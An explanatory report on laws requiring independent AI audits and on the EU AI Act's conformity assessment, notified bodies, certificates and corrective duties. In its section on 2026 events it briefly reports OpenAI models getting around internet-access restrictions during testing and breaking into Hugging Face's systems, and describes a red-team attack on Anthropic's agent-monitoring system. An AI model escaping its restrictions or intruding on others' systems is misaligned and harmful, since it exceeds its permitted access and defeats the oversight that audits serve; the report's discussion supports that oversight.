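# Laws that require independent audits of AI, and the EU AI Act's conformity assessment

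## What an independent audit is and what an audit law must settle

An independent audit of artificial intelligence is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, by a party with no stake in the result. Financial auditors have long done similar work on company accounts. Lawmakers applied the idea to AI and online services only recently, in a 2021 New York City rule on hiring software, a 2022 EU law on large online platforms, and a 2026 Illinois law on the developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses conformity assessment, an older procedure from product law in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. An outside organisation, called a notified body, carries out this assessment for some AI systems, but for many others the company does it alone, under a procedure called internal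 control. A conformity assessment is therefore not always an independent audit.

### First, second and third parties

The usual vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a document by ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards for industry. In a first-party check, the provider of a product examines it. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, like a purchaser inspecting a supplier's factory. In a third-party check, the examiner is a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

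Whether an audit counts as first-party or third-party depends on who controls the auditor. An audit by a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its direction is still first-party. This distinction matters in AI because most outside testers work at the developer's invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so through bespoke contracts, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A tester working on such terms is nominally a third party, but its actual independence depends on the contract.

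Regulators fit this scheme awkwardly, and ISO/IEC classify those who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties because they represent users. The same document distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from another's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. An auditor whom nobody controls is independent, but may not be impartial if they want next year's contract.

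### Audits and their neighbours

ISO/IEC define an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. They add that someone must define those requirements before the audit begins.

A model evaluation doesn't need such a requirement. Researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. The result is a measurement, for example that the model completes six out of ten hacking tasks. Deciding whether six is too many is a separate judgement. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. They pair it with "verification", which means confirming that a particular claim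 is true. An audit can include both evaluation and verification.

An audit that relies on tests also inherits their weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the settings of the test. An auditor can be fairly confident in reporting that a company ran its tests, but not in reporting that the tests prove the model safe.

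In a red-team test, the tester plays the adversary and tries to make the system fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one from March 2026, in which an employee of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The test was useful, but it did not establish whether Anthropic had met any standard. If the tester had found nothing, that would have been only weak evidence that there were no vulnerabilities to find.

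Certification ends in a formal statement, which outsiders can rely on, that a product, service or process meets a standard. ISO/IEC (2012), the standard for bodies that certify products, classes certification as a third-party activity and allows the certifier to be private or governmental. An audit may supply the grounds for a certificate, but many audits end in a report with mixed findings and no certificate.

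A regulator's inspection differs mainly in its authority. The inspector comes in because a statute gives a right of entry, and can usually follow up with an order or a penalty; the auditor typically comes in under a contract and leaves a report. Nuclear power, banking and meat production all have statutory on-site checks, as Charnock and colleagues point out. (In the technical vocabulary "inspection" is wider and covers examination by anyone.)

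Writers still use the word "audit" loosely. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) keeps "audit" for checks against legal obligations and calls voluntary checks "reviews". Others use the two words interchangeably, so it is safer to go by what the examiner does than by the term a document uses.

### Compliance and adequacy

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed a rule or its own published plan. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what is in the plan. Homewood and colleagues make this distinction for safety frameworks, the published plans in which AI developers set out how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had one by May 2025.

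A developer can pass a compliance audit and do badly in an adequacy assessment, and both findings can be correct. Suppose a developer promises in its plan to spend one day before every release testing whether the model helps a user make a biological weapon. It tests each model for a day, files the results and releases the model. A compliance auditor would find that the developer kept every promise. An adequacy assessor would write a highly critical report, because a day is too short to learn much and the plan names no result that would stop a release.

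The example also shows that auditing a company against its own plan gives it an incentive to promise less, or to promise vaguely, to avoid a bad finding. The auditor then has to deal with the vague promises. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this: apply the framework as written, translate it into controls (specific actions that the company either did or did not take), or translate it into processes and score how mature each one is. The translation takes a good deal of judgement, so a compliance audit is less mechanical than it sounds.

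Adequacy has a worse problem, the lack of an agreed standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) attempted to provide one by scoring companies' published frameworks against a set of criteria, but this judges only the written plans. Adequacy in the sense of Homewood and colleagues also covers how a company carries out its plan, which an outsider cannot see. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement on which AI risks are the key ones or how they might arise. This is probably one reason legislators choose compliance, since they can write down what would count as a breach.

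The public may not notice the difference. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing to describe the mismatch between what people believe an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job the auditor had. Most readers will take "passed an independent audit" to mean that the auditor found the system safe.

### Why lawmakers turned to audits

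Without an outside check, companies judge their own safety claims. Brundage and colleagues see two problems with this. First, developers cannot foresee every risk of what they build, and a cohesive team tends to talk itself out of its doubts. Second, developers have a financial interest in the result, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. Publishing more information helps only so far, because many of the details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Two years earlier, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had taken a cautious version of the same view. Its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts the value of self-assessment but holds that independent evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems. An audit may also help before it begins. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which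 employees improved their performance when they expected an audit.

Governments would struggle to do all the checking themselves, because regulators are short of specialists and rarely have access to a developer's internal systems. Brundage and colleagues present private auditors as a way to avoid depending entirely on the state's technical expertise, capacity and speed. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes related reasoning behind California's law on advanced AI. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify it. Under an audit requirement, outside auditors do part of that verification.

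Events in 2026 made the case more urgent. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reported that the document was a sign there would be no regulation for now.

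On September 21 leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published with the signatures. The statement stayed open to more countries, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access". They asked companies to meet this demand through their own safety protocols, and the statement is not binding. It does not specify who decides that an evaluator is qualified, how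 much access is sufficient, or what happens when the evaluator finds something wrong.

### Seven questions for an audit law

A law that leaves those points open may do little good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Answering seven questions shows what a given law requires: whom it covers, who audits, against what criterion, with what access, how often, who sees the report, and what must happen after a bad finding.

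An audit law can cover a use of AI (such as hiring), a type of product or a class of company. Brundage and colleagues would cover developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art in capability. Capability is close to what people worry about, but someone has to keep measuring it. American legislators have preferred a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, a cruder measure that a company can calculate itself. Voluntary audits would leave careless developers unexamined, while careful ones would pay to be audited.

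Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, AI evaluation organisations, consultancies, security auditors and law firms as possible auditors, and favour combinations of them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, proposes a minimum standard of independence under which a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. It is unclear whether enough competent auditors exist to meet these conditions.

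The audit criterion may be the statute's requirements, a technical standard or the company's plan, and this choice largely determines whether the auditor conducts a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment.

An auditor's access can range from policies and organisation charts to internal reports, staff interviews, code and monitoring systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to rate how much confidence an audit deserves, given what the auditor could see and test. They put the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out material deception by the company. Even invited investigators may have limited access. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved or directly reach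 the relevant infrastructure data. Developers reasonably object that any outsider could be a source of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. To address this risk, they propose vetting, escorts, document rooms and logs of what each reviewer opened.

Expert advice on how often to audit has changed quickly. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues suggested a review every 12 months, even in the most thorough version of their proposal. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, writing about evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access, recommended continuous assessment and a public report at least every quarter. The two proposals cover slightly different subjects, but the reason for a shorter interval applies to both. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage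 and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The audit report can stay with the company, go to its board or a regulator, or be published in full, in summary or with redactions. Redaction needs its own rules. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer can remove sensitive information, but that the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether the missing passages are relevant to the conclusions.

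An audit law must also settle what happens when an audit finds a problem. In a voluntary review, the company decides how to respond. Even the "comprehensive" option in Homewood and colleagues only delays certain actions until the company complies in key areas. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and to a government body if other mechanisms fail. A legislature can order corrective action, which no contract between auditor and client will do. It can require the company to fix the fault or, if necessary, withdraw the system, and penalize it for refusing. It can also choose to require only an audit report.

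### Places without a general audit duty

Outside the EU and a few American jurisdictions, legislators have mostly not required companies to hire an outside auditor. The UK is trying to grow a market for AI assurance instead. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 firms selling AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and projects over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, encourages providers of high-impact systems to seek certification but does not require it. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that can sway opinion. The provider may assess itself or hire an institution, and the state reviews the result. Colorado's act on high-risk systems, as passed in 2024, relied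 on companies' own impact assessments, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company suspected of a breach to hire an independent auditor, but the bill containing it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

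## The EU AI Act: assessing a high-risk system before sale

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on sale. The provider, the party that develops the system and puts it on the market, must ensure the assessment is done, sign a declaration that the system complies, and attach the CE mark, which also appears on products such as phone chargers.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this procedure in July 2026 and postponed it to December 2027 for listed uses of AI and August 2028 for products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the full text of the amended Act with the changes marked.

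### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the job it does.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed the rule. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs a third-party assessment only because it might, say, interfere with radio signals no longer meets the second condition.

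The AI Act's requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by the eleven laws in Section A of Annex I, which include those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. For Section B, which covers cars, aircraft and trains, among other things, the EU relies on each sector's own legislation to incorporate AI requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B in 2026, and the Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

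Article 6(2) covers high-risk uses, and Annex III lists 25 of them in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and elections. The list includes software that marks students' work, watches for cheating in exams or scores people's credit, but not software that detects financial fraud.

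A provider can decide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. The provider makes the decision alone, writes down its reasons before sale, and registers the system in an EU database. The 2024 text also required a short summary of those reasons in the database, but the Digital Omnibus removed that requirement. Outsiders will therefore see which exemption the provider claimed, but not why. A national authority can still ask for the full reasoning. The Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, and it published a draft on May 19.

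This makes classification a weak point in the procedure. A provider that wrongly decides its system is exempt will skip all the later requirements, and nobody outside the company has to approve that decision.

### What the provider has to show

Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and taking measures against them. The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it fixed in advance. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

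Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The system must keep logs automatically. The provider must give deployers, the parties that use the system in their own work, instructions that cover how accurate it is and when it may cause harm. People must be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

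These articles contain almost no numbers. They don't specify how many false matches are too many for a face-identification system, or how representative a set of CVs has to be. Someone has to judge whether the system is good enough, so the AI Act's requirements are closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit of the company's own plan. This is stricter in principle, but in practice it depends heavily on who makes the judgement.

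Article 17 requires the company itself to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures that keep its work consistent. The article lists thirteen elements, including design control, testing before and after development, data management, incident reporting, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. The effort may be proportionate to the company's size, and many small companies can comply with some elements in a simplified form.

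The evidence goes into the technical documentation, a file whose minimum contents are set out in Annex IV. They include the main design choices and their trade-offs, where the data came from and how people labelled it, the system's accuracy for particular groups, and test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff. The provider must complete the file before sale, keep it up to date, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the sale. Whoever carries out the conformity assessment works mainly from this file, which the public has no right to see.

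### Harmonised standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Articles 8 to 15 leave out. A harmonised standard is one that a European standardisation organisation has written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, any system that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

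A provider can meet the requirements without using these standards, but it then has to describe its solutions in detail and convince whoever examines them. If a provider does use the standards, an authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that a particular system falls short.

If the standardisation organisations turn down the Commission's request, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights, the Commission can write common specifications itself. Following these gives a provider the same presumption of conformity. They are slightly less optional than harmonised standards, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

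Standards for AI have taken longer than planned, which the Digital Omnibus gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The delay also affects biometric systems, because the existence of standards determines whether the provider needs an outside assessor.

### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns each kind of system to a procedure.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
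|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, police, migration, justice and elections) | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
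| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body, or a public authority for police, immigration, asylum and EU bodies |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section B | The sector's own procedure, outside Article 43 | Depends on the sector |

Annex VI sets out three steps for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the documentation. No outsider reads the result unless an authority later asks for it. A provider may hire an auditor, but the auditor's opinion has no legal role in this procedure.

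Annex III lists three biometric uses: identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, and recognising their emotions. For these, the provider must go to a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or if it has applied the standard only in part. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider must also go to a notified body, but only for the restricted part. Every provider of a high-risk biometric system will therefore need a notified body until there are standards or specifications it can apply in full.

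A company that sells biometric systems can usually choose any notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already on the market, takes the notified body's place. For these systems, that is a data protection authority or one that meets the same conditions of independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the job for EU institutions. This keeps police secrets from private firms, but the same authority certifies a system before sale and regulates it afterwards, so it may have to admit that it was wrong to certify it.

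This rule only matters for systems that go through Annex VII. An AI lie detector for the police falls under point 6 of Annex III, and a tool that estimates whether a traveller will overstay a visa falls under point 7. Their providers use internal control instead, so neither a notified body nor a public authority assesses these systems before use.

The Act also has an emergency exception. A market surveillance authority can allow a system onto its national market for a limited time before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must itself conclude that the system meets the requirements. In the most urgent cases, the police can start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use.

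### What a notified body may see and test

A notified body is usually a private testing or certification company. A national notifying authority checks its competence, then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the body holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it has other evidence. Under Article 31, the body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with its independent judgement. It must have suitable expert staff permanently available. Each body can assess only the kinds of AI that its notification covers. Since 2026, these kinds have been set out in a list of codes, which separates face identification from emotion recognition, for example,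 and image processing from generative AI.

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body and declares in writing that it has not sent the same application to any other. This prevents a company from starting several assessments in parallel and keeping the most favourable one. The notified body then examines the company's quality management system and the technical documentation for the particular AI system.

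The notified body starts with the documentation and gets more access in stages. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it must get full access to the training, validation and testing data, which the provider can give remotely. It can require more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can see the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking and made a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

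That is considerable access on paper, and more than METR and Redwood Research had when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. But the review starts with documentation written by the provider, and if that looks convincing, a body under pressure to finish will probably stop there.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product under Annex I. The provider can have it extended after a re-assessment. The body can also refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate.

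During the certificate's life, the notified body carries out periodic audits to make sure that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system, but Annex VII doesn't set how often. The provider must let the auditors into the premises where its staff design, develop and test the AI. The auditors may test certified systems again but don't have to, so a follow-up audit may cover the company's procedures in detail yet provide little evidence of how the system now performs. The notified body gives the provider a report of each audit.

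Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", whichever procedure the provider used the first time. This means a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. Under Annex VII, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to start a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change requires a new assessment. For software that changes every few weeks, these decisions are at least as important as the first assessment.

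The Digital Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment required for the systems it supervises, which are mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or runs inside a very large online platform. The AI Office must delegate the assessment to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

### Declaration, CE mark and registration

After the assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and states that it complies with the Act. By signing it, the provider takes responsibility for compliance, even if a notified body has issued a certificate.

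The provider then attaches the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so buyers can tell from the mark whether one was responsible. Importers must verify that the provider has carried out the right procedure and drawn up the documents, but they don't have to repeat the assessment.

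Finally, the provider registers itself and the system in an EU database. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of how it works, and copies of the declaration and any certificate. Most entries will be public. Police, migration and border-control systems go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Member states register critical infrastructure systems nationally. Only Annex III systems must be registered, so a product that is high-risk only under Annex I does not appear.

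### Three systems

A company that sells software to rank job applicants by their CVs has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Point 4 of Annex III covers software that filters applications and evaluates candidates. The exemption in Article 6(3) is not available because ranking people by their likely performance at work is a form of profiling, though a tool that only converted CVs into a common format might qualify. The company would check, for instance, whether the CVs it used for training are representative of the people who will apply, and whether the software marks down women or older applicants.

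The company then assesses itself under Annex VI. If it concludes that the software complies, it signs the declaration, attaches a CE mark with no number, registers the software and starts selling. It receives no certificate that would expire. An employer must tell applicants if it uses the software, but neither the employer nor the applicants can read the analysis of bias in the technical documentation.

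A second company sells software that compares faces on camera footage with a database of wanted people. This is remote biometric identification under point 1 of Annex III. Software that only confirms that a traveller matches their passport does not count, because the Act excludes one-to-one verification. The company must design the system so that nobody acts on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for the police if the requirement would be disproportionate.

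Without harmonised standards or common specifications, the company has to follow the procedure in Annex VII. A notified body would examine the system if the customer were, for example, a private venue operator (assuming other laws permit that use at all), and the market surveillance authority would do so if the customer were a police force. Either examiner could ask for the training images, order tests on groups where it suspects a higher error rate, and run its own tests. The certificate would last at most four years. Before using the software, the police would also have to assess its impact on fundamental rights and notify the market surveillance authority of the result, but this is again a self-assessment.

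If harmonised standards cover all the requirements and the company applies them fully, it can choose internal control instead, even for the version it sells to the police. The face-identification system would then go on sale with no more outside scrutiny than the CV software.

The third example is software that looks for tumours in chest scans. The EU regulation on medical devices is listed in Section A of Annex I, and it requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software. The software therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk. Its manufacturer follows the medical device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it. The manufacturer prepares one set of technical documentation and one declaration for both laws. The rules from Annex VII on access to data, further tests, access to the model and periodic audits also apply.

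Under the 2026 amendment, a notified body that already certifies medical devices can also assess the AI requirements if its existing notification shows that it meets the AI Act's main conditions on independence and competence. This avoids having two assessors for one device, but the body may have little experience with machine learning. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

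For other products, some laws in Section A let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do this, as long as it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The 2026 amendment states that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a third party.

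Fairly few high-risk systems therefore need an outside assessor. Of the 25 uses in Annex III, only the three biometric ones can require assessment by a notified body, and even their providers could choose to assess themselves if standards covered all the Act's requirements. For AI in products, the requirement for an outside assessor comes from the product's own safety law, which in most cases already required one before the AI Act. The Act adds to what that assessor must check, but it newly requires outside assessment for very few systems.

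### The argument over self-assessment

The EU took its default from product law. For many ordinary goods, the manufacturer knows the product best, signs the declaration alone and bears the responsibility, and the authorities check what is on sale. In the preamble to the AI Act, lawmakers wrote that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but the uses in Annex III involve a different kind of risk, so outside assessment should be limited, at least in an initial phase. For example, a firm that tests lift brakes may not know how to test whether software marks pupils' essays fairly.

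Assessors are also scarce, as they are for medical devices. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release, cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said that a certificate for a medical device takes more than 13 months. It also reports a queue of more than 15,000 applications for 51 bodies. The company that issued it sells software to speed up these assessments, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. But Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate bodies for AI-enabled devices. Sending every CV-screening and exam-marking tool into the same system in 2027 would probably have produced a long queue and rushed assessments.

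Cost is a weaker argument. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verification might cost a supplier €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or about 2% to 4% of the price. Actual fees may be higher, but a year's wait would probably hurt a small company more than the fees would.

Some of the critics came from inside the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion on the draft in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for third-party assessment of high-risk systems as a general rule. One reason to agree with them is that checking products after sale works partly because customers report faults, and for many uses in Annex III, the people affected often don't know that something went wrong. Someone whose toaster catches fire will notice and complain, but an applicant wrongly rejected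 by a hiring tool sees only a rejection email and cannot compare their result with those of other applicants.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Act's reliance on standards in 2021, arguing that the real rule-making would take place in standardisation. Most civil society groups, unlike companies, cannot afford to send experts to years of committee meetings. This imbalance matters less for cybersecurity than for questions such as how much error rates may differ between ethnic groups. An engineering committee can specify how to measure the difference, but it has no special authority to decide how much of it people should accept.

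Defenders of self-assessment can reply that outside assessors miss things too. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited its quality management system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices. Audits that rely on a company's paperwork can miss serious fraud, and a follow-up audit under Annex VII could have the same weakness. But the case is a stronger argument for better access and surprise visits than for dropping outside assessment, since a company that would deceive its auditor is unlikely to be more honest when it assesses itself.

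Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III without a new law, although the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Both tests favour keeping the current rules. Certification companies have little reason to train experts in hiring or exam software while no law requires providers to send them any, so the capacity that the Commission is supposed to wait for may never develop. Evidence about internal control will also be limited, because the procedure produces no report that outsiders routinely read. The Commission will depend on what national authorities find after sale, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in designating those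 authorities one week before the August 2025 deadline.

The shortage of outside assessors is a good reason to start with self-assessment in 2027, but that reason gets weaker every year that nobody addresses the shortage. Article 43(6) lets the Commission apply only parts of the notified-body procedure, so it could, for example, have an outside body test CV-screening tools for discrimination and leave the rest of the assessment to the provider.

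## The EU AI Act: failed assessments, corrective action and the delayed start

When a high-risk system turns out to be faulty, the AI Act requires its provider to correct it or take it off the market, and a national authority can force the provider to do so. If a notified body issued a certificate for the system, that body can withdraw the certificate. These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them six days before they would have applied to the uses listed in Annex III.

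### Refusing or withdrawing a certificate

Under Annex VII, a notified body that concludes a system does not meet the requirements must refuse the certificate and give the provider detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with it, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Retraining may require months of new data collection, while a provider can rewrite poor instructions in a week.

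Under Article 45, the notified body must report a refusal to its notifying authority and to the other notified bodies, so a rejected provider can't quietly look for a more lenient assessor. The EU database records certificates but not refusals, so the public does not hear about them. Once harmonised standards exist, a rejected provider of biometric systems may be able to apply them in full and then assess the system itself, because nothing in Article 43 prevents this. It would have to fix the faults to do so honestly, but no outsider would check the fixes.

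Article 44 applies after certification, when a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements. The body must then suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the fault, unless the provider corrects the system by a deadline the body sets. The Act doesn't limit how long that deadline can be. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

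A notified body cannot order a recall; only a public authority can. A system may therefore stay on the market after it loses its certificate, and Article 45 does not require the notified body to tell the market surveillance authority that it has withdrawn the certificate. However, losing the certificate would give the provider good reason to think that its system breaks the rules, and Article 20 would then oblige it to act.

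### Warning signs and the PIP case

The Act does not specify how thoroughly a notified body must look for faults. The closest guide is a court judgment about medical devices. PIP, the French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants themselves. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

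Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

The Court answered in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) on February 16, 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to read business records or make surprise visits, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations once it had evidence that a device might not comply. It also said that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a negligent body must compensate them. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, a Paris appeal court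 found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

Like the older rules, Annex VII of the AI Act leaves much optional, including new tests during follow-up audits. If a court followed *Schmitt*, those tests would probably become compulsory once the body had evidence of a problem, such as several complaints that a face-identification system kept mistaking members of one group for suspects. The ruling's weakness is that an auditor who checks very little will rarely find warning signs. TÜV Rheinland might have noticed the problem from the invoices, but it had no duty to read them without some earlier evidence.

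Lawmakers have since tightened the rules for medical devices. The EU's 2017 regulation requires a surveillance audit at least every 12 months and an unannounced one at least every five years. These audits will also cover AI that reads chest scans. Annex VII of the AI Act sets no minimum frequency for auditing the provider of a biometric system and doesn't mention unannounced audits.

### What the provider must do after sale

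Once customers are using a high-risk system, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Under the 2024 text, the Commission had to impose a template for this plan. The Digital Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027.

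Under Article 20, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The words "reason to consider" mean that a provider can't escape the duty by ignoring an obvious fault in its own monitoring data. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, and recalling it also means taking back or putting out of use the copies customers already have. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers.

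Under Article 20, a provider only has to inform the authorities if its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider is the first to judge whether there is such a risk. If it finds, for example, that its software has not been keeping proper logs, it may conclude that nobody is at risk, repair the fault and tell only its customers.

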